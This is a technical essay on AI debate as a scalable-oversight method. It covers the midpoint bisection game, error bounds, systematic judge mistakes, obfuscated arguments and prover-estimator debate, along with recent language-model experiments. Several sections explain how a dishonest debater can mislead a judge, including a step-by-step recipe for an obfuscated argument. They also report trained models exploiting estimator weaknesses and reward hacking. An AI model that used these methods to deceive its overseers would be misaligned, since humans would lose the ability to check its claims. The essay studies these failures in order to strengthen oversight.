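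The protocol doesn't bisect a random run because the configuration halfway through doesn't exist until someone has drawn every earlier random bit, and each draw can depend on the ones before it. The debaters therefore need T rounds instead of log₂ T. The judge looks only at the step where Bob stops, or at the last bit, and so avoids most of this work.

### How small errors add up

The judge can measure a probability only approximately, so Alice can introduce small errors without being caught. Suppose a machine asks 1,000 questions and outputs 1 only if every answer is yes. If every yes is certain, the machine always outputs 1. If Alice lowers the probability of each yes to 99.9%, the machine outputs 1 only about 37% of the time. The judge would have trouble detecting an error of a tenth of a percentage point at any single step.

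Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore restrict the theorem to machines that do not magnify such errors too much. A machine M is K-Lipschitz at an oracle O if, for every input x and every other oracle O′,

|P[M^O(x) = 1] − P[M^O′(x) = 1]| ≤ K · max_z |P[O(z) = 1] − P[O′(z) = 1]|.

Here M^O is the machine with oracle O, P is probability, and z ranges over all possible questions. If two oracles differ by at most one percentage point on every question, the machine's output probabilities differ by at most K points. (The paper prints < instead of ≤, but that fails when O′ is the same as O.)

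K is 1 for a machine that asks one question and repeats the answer, and 1,000 for the machine that needs 1,000 yeses. Redundancy can keep K low. If a machine asks the same question 101 times and takes the majority, and the oracle answers yes 90% of the time, K is about 2, because small changes to that 90% hardly affect the majority.

For a K-Lipschitz machine that takes T steps and asks questions of length l, Theorem 6.2 gives a debate with these properties:

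- An honest debater runs in time O(K² T log T).
- The judge runs in time O(K² + l log T).
- The judge asks the oracle O(K²) questions.
- The judge accepts with probability at least 3/5 if Alice is right, and at most 2/5 if she is wrong.

The honest side may lose up to two debates in five, partly because the machine can give the wrong output up to a third of the time. Taking a majority vote over about 130 separate debates would raise the honest side's chance of winning to 99%.

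The judge's work grows as K² because keeping the output error small requires detecting errors of about 1/K in a single probability, which takes a number of samples proportional to K². Any machine that takes T steps is K-Lipschitz for some K proportional to T, but the theorem reduces the judge's work only if K is well below √T. Otherwise K² is at least as large as the number of questions in the whole run, so the judge saves no work compared with asking them all.

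### Twenty million answers to one question

The constants in the theorem are very large. The protocol sets d = 150K, rounded up, and the judge takes

r = 192 d² log 100

samples. The proof implies a natural logarithm, so for K = 1 this comes to 192 × 22,500 × 4.605, or about 20 million. For K = 10 it is about 2 billion.

In the caffeine example, suppose Alice says that 75% of raters would find a clear flaw in a study, and Bob stops her there. The judge has to collect 20 million independent opinions on that study, and Alice loses if the result differs from 75% by a sixth of a percentage point or more. A panel of 1,000 raters would have a margin of error of almost three percentage points.

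Brown-Cohen and colleagues did not optimise these numbers. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard sharper bound on sampling error, would reduce 20 million to about 3.3 million without changing the protocol. They also checked the theorem in Lean, using different constants, and advise readers to trust the Lean constants if in doubt. Still, any version that needs this level of precision would take hundreds of thousands of answers. The theorem shows that the number of human answers need not grow with the length of the run, but the protocol as printed is far from practical for human judges.

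### When the judge is wrong about the deciding step

In all these theorems, the correct result is whatever the machine would output using the oracle's actual answers. If the oracle is a person, that person's mistakes count as correct answers. A debate can save nearly all the human work of running the machine in full, but it cannot make the result more accurate.

A machine can include some protection against the judge's mistakes, for example by asking three questions and taking the majority answer. Suppose the true answer to all three is yes, but the judge wrongly believes the second answer is no. The majority is yes either way. But if Alice reports three yeses, Bob can steer the dispute to the second question. The judge says no and Alice loses, although her final answer is right. To win, she has to report yes, no, yes. The protection therefore works only if the honest debater predicts the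 judge's mistakes and includes them in her account of the run.

Taking a majority vote of several judges reduces random mistakes. If each judge is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of 11 is wrong about 3 times in 10,000. This adds little work in the midpoint game, because only the last step goes to the judges. But voting doesn't correct a mistake that most people share. If 60% of judges have the same misconception, a majority of 11 is wrong 75% of the time and a majority of 101 is wrong 98% of the time.

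Shared mistakes are likely in practice. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, in *Confirmation Bias*, warn that human evaluators' biases can cause systematic errors in oversight. Irving and colleagues suggest choosing better judges, training them, and finding out which questions they cannot judge reliably. Chen and colleagues suggest rephrasing the question, which could help if the mistake comes from the wording, but probably not if it comes from a false belief.

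A 2025 post from the UK AI Security Institute, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, tries to account for human error within the game. It assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions and that nobody knows which ones. Bob gets a rule that marks up to that fraction of all questions as unreliable, and whenever the judge asks a marked question, Bob may replace the answer. When both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only if her argument holds up against every set of errors of that size.

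This may be too strict. A reader of the post objected that only a tiny fraction of all possible questions are relevant to any one dispute, so Bob might be able to mark all the relevant ones. In the midpoint game, he would need to mark only one question that the result depends on.

The fraction ε also depends on which questions are used to measure it. People might be wrong on 1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters might steer nearly every dispute to one of those. According to the post, the debaters' behaviour shows which questions they bring to the judge. Researchers could measure the error rate on those questions, but only where they have a more reliable way to find the right answer.

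## Bisecting arguments whose middle nobody has computed

In their 2018 paper, Irving and colleagues proposed halving any long chain of reasoning, not just computations. Six choices between halves would narrow a 64-step argument to a single step.

This works well for some short arguments. Suppose an ice cube with an air bubble inside floats in a glass of water. Alice argues in four steps that the water level stays the same when the cube melts:

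1. A floating object displaces its own weight of water.
2. The air in the bubble weighs almost nothing, so the cube displaces as much water as its ice weighs.
3. The ice melts into the same weight of water.
4. That water exactly fills the space the cube took up below the surface, so the level does not change.

The midpoint is the conclusion of step 2. If Bob rejects it, he disputes the first two steps, and if he accepts it, he disputes the last two. The midpoint fits in one sentence and is all that the last two steps need from the first two. Anyone who knows some physics can look for a mistake in either half.

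### What halving borrows from computation

The proof of the midpoint game assumes, among other things that often fail for longer arguments, that Alice can state the midpoint exactly and briefly. A configuration contains everything that determines the rest of the run, but the conclusion of half an argument usually does not. If step 50 of a 64-step proof uses a definition from step 3 and a lemma from step 17, the conclusion of step 32 is not enough to continue from. Alice could list everything she has established so far, but that list may be almost as long as the first half. If she leaves out something the second half needs, the second half no longer follows from her midpoint, even if the whole argument is sound.

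The midpoint game also needs a fixed rule for each step. The judge can work out a machine's one correct next configuration, but reasonable people can disagree about whether a prose step such as "so the witness was probably wrong about the time" follows. Steps that each look acceptable can also add up to a weak argument. If each of 64 steps has a 99% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all of them are right is only 53%. An honest Bob can say that the argument is unreliable, but he can't point to a half that is false.

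Finally, Bob has to be able to tell which half is false. In a dispute about a program, he can run the program to find out, but he can't do this with an argument about physics or history. He may have good reasons of his own to reject the conclusion and still not know where Alice's argument goes wrong.

### Debates between people

OpenAI researchers ran into all three difficulties in the second half of 2019, when they tested debate on people. Two people who understood a physics puzzle debated it before a judge who did not (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, *Writeup*, 2020). One defended the correct answer honestly, and the other defended a clearly worse one. The puzzles came from the book *Thinking Physics* and included one about an ice cube with an air bubble. The researchers wanted judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

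In the early debates, debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text. This did not work reliably, even with motivated judges who spent about an hour on each debate. Dishonest debaters ignored questions or steered the discussion elsewhere. In one debate, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still be the same if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest debater pretended not to know what "varying" meant and asked a question of their own.

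Alice can't do this in the midpoint game because the rules allow her only one kind of move, so the team introduced stricter rules. In each round, both debaters made an argument of two to four claims in at most 250 characters and raised objections to the other's argument. They could concede an objection or challenge it, and one challenged objection became the subject of the next round. The judge decided the whole debate on its last round, which was supposed to concern one narrow claim. To be cautious, the team let the dishonest debater choose which objection to pursue.

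These rules made evasion harder but exposed a problem with ambiguity. Barnes and colleagues illustrate it with a small version of the prime-counting game, in which Alice claims there are five primes up to 10, when there are only four. She could say that three of them are no larger than 5 and that two are "between 5 and 10". The first part is true. The second is true only if "between" includes 5, in which case she has counted 5 twice. Bob cannot tell what to attack until she says what she means by "between".

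In a real debate the ambiguity was harder to spot. A dishonest debater argued that when trapped air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but this doesn't make the water spill over. If "the iceberg" includes the air, its displacement doesn't increase, though an increase would make the water spill over. Each half is true on one reading, but no reading makes both true. So if Alice can change what her midpoint means after Bob has chosen a half, a false claim may not have a false half.

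A debater can avoid this by defining every term, but 250 characters leave little room for definitions. Barnes and colleagues show that the same thing happens in the midpoint game if configurations are too long for the judge and Alice only describes them vaguely. Of the exact configurations that match her midpoint, many may then fit the left endpoint and many others the right, while none fits both. Their remedy was cross-examination, which makes Alice settle in advance what she meant.

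Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes further rules that the team had added by December 2020. A dishonest debater could divide a question into parts that were all true but did not support the answer, so each round included a separate question about whether the parts supported it. In halving terms, this gave Bob the third option of accepting both halves but denying that they add up to the whole.

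Uncertain steps needed a different scoring rule. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and Bob says 98% while Alice says 99.99%. If the judge rewards whoever is closer to the outcome, Alice wins 98% of the time by exaggerating. Barnes and Christiano therefore used a rule that penalises confident mistakes heavily enough that she loses on average.

### When neither debater knows which half is wrong

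One problem remained after all these changes. Barnes played both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She believed that, without friction, the water must squirt equally far from both, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But as the dishonest debater, she could use Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed, to argue that one pipe squirts farther. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong but could not find the flaw.

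The 2020 write-up calls this the long computation problem, and Barnes and Christiano later renamed it the obfuscated argument problem. In an obfuscated argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is false, so some step must be wrong. Neither knows which step it is, so Alice doesn't have to hide the flaw from Bob.

A calculation can prove that a number is not prime without revealing its factors. If p is an odd prime, 2^(p−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p. Dividing 2^90 by 91 leaves 64, so 91 is not prime, though this doesn't tell us that its factors are 7 and 13. Those are easy to find, but Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048, a 2,048-bit number that nobody is known to have factored. Alice picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. Bob can prove that at least one of these claims is false, but if he could always say which one, he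 could find the factors.

In this midpoint game, a machine tries possible factors one after another, and Alice's midpoint is the claim that it has found none halfway through. The theorem still applies, since Bob would win if he could run the machine, but the run could take as many as 2^1,024 steps. Both debaters know the answer only from a shortcut that bypasses the run and gives them no information about its middle.

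Bob therefore has to choose blindly, like the judge who tossed a coin in the eight-step example. After k blind choices, his chance of reaching a single flawed step among 2^k is 1 in 2^k. With 2^20 steps, he would need about 727,000 debates for an even chance of finding the flaw, so the judge might as well check most of the argument.

Bob's chances improve if the argument has many flaws, but Alice can often keep the number small. Barnes and colleagues imagine debaters who can count certain objects exactly in a small interval but can only estimate the count in larger ones. Suppose they happen to know the exact total for an interval 1,024 times the size of the small one, and Alice overstates it by eight. She estimates the count for each half and adds half the surplus to each. Each claim is now about four too high, which is too little for Bob to detect with his own estimates. After ten rounds,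 the average surplus in the remaining interval is 8/1,024, or 1/128 of an object. If the estimates are good, her claim about that interval is almost certainly correct.

### How to build an obfuscated argument

Barnes and Christiano also give a recipe in formal logic that works for any false claim F. As a midpoint, Alice chooses a statement A that neither debater can settle and that seems equally likely to be true or false. She then claims that A is true and that A implies F. If A is true, the second claim is false. If A is false, the first claim is false and the second is true, because in formal logic a false statement implies anything.

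In the next round, she defends each claim with another statement that nobody can settle. She uses B to defend the claim that A is true:

- 1a: B implies A.
- 1b: If B implies A, then A is true.

She uses C to defend the claim that A implies F:

- 2a: C implies that A implies F.
- 2b: If C implies that A implies F, then A implies F.

Exactly one of these four claims is false:

| A | Other statement | False claim |
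|---|---|---|
| True | C is true | 2a |
| True | C is false | 2b |
| False | B is true | 1a |
| False | B is false | 1b |

As far as Bob knows, all four cases are equally likely. After k rounds there are 2^k claims, and only one is false. In a dispute about a computation, a midpoint has to be a configuration of one particular machine, which Bob can compare with the true run. In an argument, almost any statement whose truth is unknown can serve as the midpoint.

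In ordinary language, Alice looks for a relevant-sounding claim that has about an even chance of being true if her answer is wrong. Barnes and Christiano thought they could build arguments this way for all the physics questions they were studying.

The judge can't solve this by ruling against Alice whenever Bob says there must be a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about a sound argument. Two of the team's honest arguments had around 30 claims each with less than half of the argument written out, and an error in any of many claims could have undermined the whole argument. The claims the judge checks are all correct when Alice is honest and almost all correct when she is using an obfuscated argument.

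Barnes and Christiano did not expect the factoring example itself to cause trouble, because Bob could probably explain to the judge why factors are harder to find than errors in the proof of a primality test. In the physics debates, he had no such explanation. They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if random checks would be likely to find a flaw, either because the argument is short or because it would take many flaws to make it fail. Under that rule, debate between polynomial-time debaters reaches only MA, not PSPACE. MA is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have a short proof that a polynomial-time judge can check using coin tosses.

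The problem of obfuscated arguments was still open in 2025. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) names them as the main way a debate could fail to match the full argument it stands for. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes avoiding them as an active area of research.

### A second oracle for the debaters' shortcuts

Obfuscation seems to conflict with the 2023 theorems, in which an honest debater with limited computing power can always win. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains this apparent conflict by adding a second oracle to the one that models human judgement. The second oracle represents what a debater has learned to recognise without working through the steps. It can answer yes, no or "I don't know", and it can answer everything the first oracle can, and more. Each of its answers has a longer justification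 that relies only on human judgement.

Suppose Alice's argument uses 1,000 answers from the second oracle, and each would take 1,000 steps to justify to a person. The full justification would have a million steps, which may be too many for either debater to produce. A two-level debate appears to need only about 2,000 answers and steps in total. Alice first lists her 1,000 answers, and Bob names one that is wrong. Alice then writes out the 1,000 steps behind that answer, Bob names a wrong step, and the judge checks it.

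This fails if the second oracle answers "I don't know" to all 1,000 questions. Alice can invent the answers, and in the worst case only one of them is wrong. To find it, Bob has to work through the justification for every answer, which takes the million steps that the debate was supposed to avoid.

The post suggests that Bob could test whether Alice can answer questions of this kind. In the factoring example, he multiplies two primes of his own and asks a fresh copy of Alice about the product. If the copy claims that there is no factor in a range where Bob put one, he can prove it wrong. This works only if his question looks exactly like the ones in the debate. A reader pointed out that the copy could answer that it doesn't know. The test would then need a way to show that the two questions are equally hard, and nobody had found a useful one.

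Bob can't always invent a question with a known answer. Suppose the puzzle is to find an input that makes a cryptographic hash function produce a fixed output. Finding even one solution is hard, so Bob has no solved example to use. But if each puzzle has its own target output, he can pick an input first and compute the target from it.

### Stating probabilities instead of choosing a half

A later protocol no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. In prover-estimator debate, which *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* introduces, Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator:

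1. Alice answers the question, and Bob states the probability that the correct answer is yes.
2. Alice divides the current claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. Alice picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim, and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 until the claim is simple enough for the judge to check.

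Alice earns points by predicting in which direction Bob's estimates are wrong. With k rounds to go, her reward is

(1/ρ)^k × s × (v − p).

Here p is the probability that Bob gave for the current claim in the previous round. Alice sets s to +1 if she thinks p is too low, −1 if too high and 0 if about right. The judge draws a combination of subclaims at random using Bob's new probabilities, and v is 1 if that combination makes the current claim true and 0 otherwise. In the last round, v is the judge's own verdict. The number ρ, which is at least 1, sets how much more later rounds count. Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Alice also gets a small opening reward if her answer matches a random draw from Bob's first estimate.

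Suppose an argument has eight steps, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob is sure the conclusion is false, so Alice gets no opening reward. When she splits the argument in half, he says exactly one of the halves is true and each is equally likely to be. She picks a half and splits it, and he gives each quarter a 75% chance of being true. She picks a quarter and splits it, and he gives each of its two steps an 87.5% chance. His estimates are consistent throughout, so Alice gains nothing on average in these rounds.

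The judge then checks one step. If Alice always says that Bob's estimate is too low, she gains 1/8 of a point in the seven cases out of eight where the step is correct and loses 7/8 of a point in the remaining case. On average, the obfuscated argument earns her nothing, even though Bob never found the flaw.

If the argument is sound and Alice can answer every question that comes up, a dishonest Bob can't keep denying it. In each round she picks the subclaim where his estimate is furthest from the truth, until he has to contradict an earlier estimate or disagree with the judge. Later rounds count for more, so her gain at that point outweighs any earlier losses.

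### Why the guarantee does not help a chain of steps

This defence of a true claim works only if small errors about the subclaims have a limited effect on the claim they support. The paper calls a division of a claim ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in each subclaim's probability make the claim come out wrong with probability at most ρ × ε.

Suppose Alice claims that most of 12 studies found a drug effective, and she counts eight that did. Her claim fails only if she is wrong about at least two of the eight. If Bob picks two of the eight at random and supposes she is wrong about both, each of the eight has a one in four chance of being wrong, and her claim is certain to fail. The claim is then four times as likely to fail as any one study is to be wrong, so ρ is 4. An argument in two halves fails if either half does, so errors of ε in each half can add up to 2ε, and ρ is 2.

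For a debate that divides claims d times, the theorem says:

- If Alice is honest, can answer every question that comes up and divides her claims stably, her expected reward is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does.
- For any strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob who limits her average reward to 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small amount η.

Alice therefore does best by answering correctly. But the size of the reward matters too, because a very small one takes a great many debates to detect. Repeated halving of a T-step argument has d = log₂ T and ρ = 2, so the guaranteed reward is

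1/2^(log₂ T + 1) = 1/(2T).

A Bob who chooses halves blindly finds a single flaw with probability 1/T, so for an argument whose steps must all be correct, the theorem's guarantee is no better than blind halving. The bound on Bob's size also grows with 1/η², and the guarantee is only useful if η is smaller than the reward. For halving, the bound therefore grows at least as fast as T², which is more than the number of steps in the full argument.

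The protocol is more useful when claims rest on overlapping evidence. With three levels of 12 studies each, a blind search has 12³ = 1,728 end points, while prover-estimator debate has 4³ = 64. The paper suggests handling the two kinds of argument separately. Debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and use prover-estimator debate for the rest.

Even for stable arguments, the bound on Bob's size includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is about 69 billion when q is 12. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but its procedure for constructing him works only when the true answers are known. If Alice knows a true answer but has only unstable arguments for it, the protocol rejects them. The main theorem in the 2025 preprint contained an error because the preprint defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and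 fixed the error, and the July 2026 version uses the definition above.

Barnes commented on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a post that announced the protocol. She praised the formal work but did not think it solved the examples from her 2020 post. She seems right, since those examples are mostly long arguments in which one mistake is fatal. In the same discussion, Irving wrote that experiments since 2020 had been too underpowered to detect obfuscated arguments. He called for more debates with people and for datasets designed to reveal the problem.

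### Experiments with language models

As of December 2026, no experiment with language models appears to have tested midpoint halving itself. The closest is in *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026), which tested prover-estimator debate. Guan and Hou trained two copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with about a billion parameters, to debate multiple-choice questions about passages often several thousand words long. Larger models, gpt-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, stood in for the human judge. Training ran for up to 100 iterations, with three debates per claim and five estimator updates for every prover update.

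The debates did not lead to truthful reasoning. The models exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into uninformative behaviour. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what training teaches, not just to the size of the models. But a billion-parameter model may be too weak to divide a claim sensibly or estimate probabilities well, so the result is weak evidence about larger ones. Guan and Hou also trained the estimator on the larger models' verdicts about individual subclaims, which would not be available in a real obfuscated argument.

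Other recent experiments use stronger models but shorter disputes, mostly in areas where researchers can check the answers:

- Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer. Debate did better only when the judge was capable enough.
- *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* used Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini as debaters on coding, puzzle and mathematics tasks. Choosing the best of ten attempts raised accuracy by 20–40%, and extra rounds made it harder to exploit the judge. Optimising the critic as well as the proposer made no measurable difference.
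- Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* trained models on mathematics. When a single model learned from a judge's scores, the scores kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. Training with debate reduced this problem.

These results are encouraging for debate in general, but they don't show that a debater can find one flaw in an argument too long for either side to check.

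Another group of studies asks models to find the first mistake in a written chain of reasoning. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) and *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) both give a model its whole solution in numbered steps and ask for the number of the first wrong one. Neither uses bisection or an opponent. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) inserts a single error into arithmetic chains and equation solutions. Qwen-3-4B-Instruct often named the exact step, and occasionally a much later one. Real mistakes can be harder to locate because, as *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) points out, the first step that looks wrong may only reveal an earlier error.

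A researcher who knows the correct answer could also search such a chain by halving. They keep the first half of a failed solution and have the model finish it several times. If any attempt succeeds, the search moves to the second half; otherwise it moves to the first. But eight failed attempts are only weak evidence that the model cannot reach the correct answer from that point, because a model with a true success rate of 20% would fail all eight about 17% of the time. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) found that an estimated success rate could fall to zero and then recover at a later step.

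Halving would still end at a step where the estimate dropped to zero, but that might not be the step that ruined the solution. In the midpoint game, any wrong step defeats Alice, so it doesn't matter which one Bob finds. To identify the decisive step, the study instead uses the highest success rate at the current step or any later one, which never rises as the solution goes on. Halving could search these values reliably, but calculating even one requires estimates for all the later steps, so halving would save little work.
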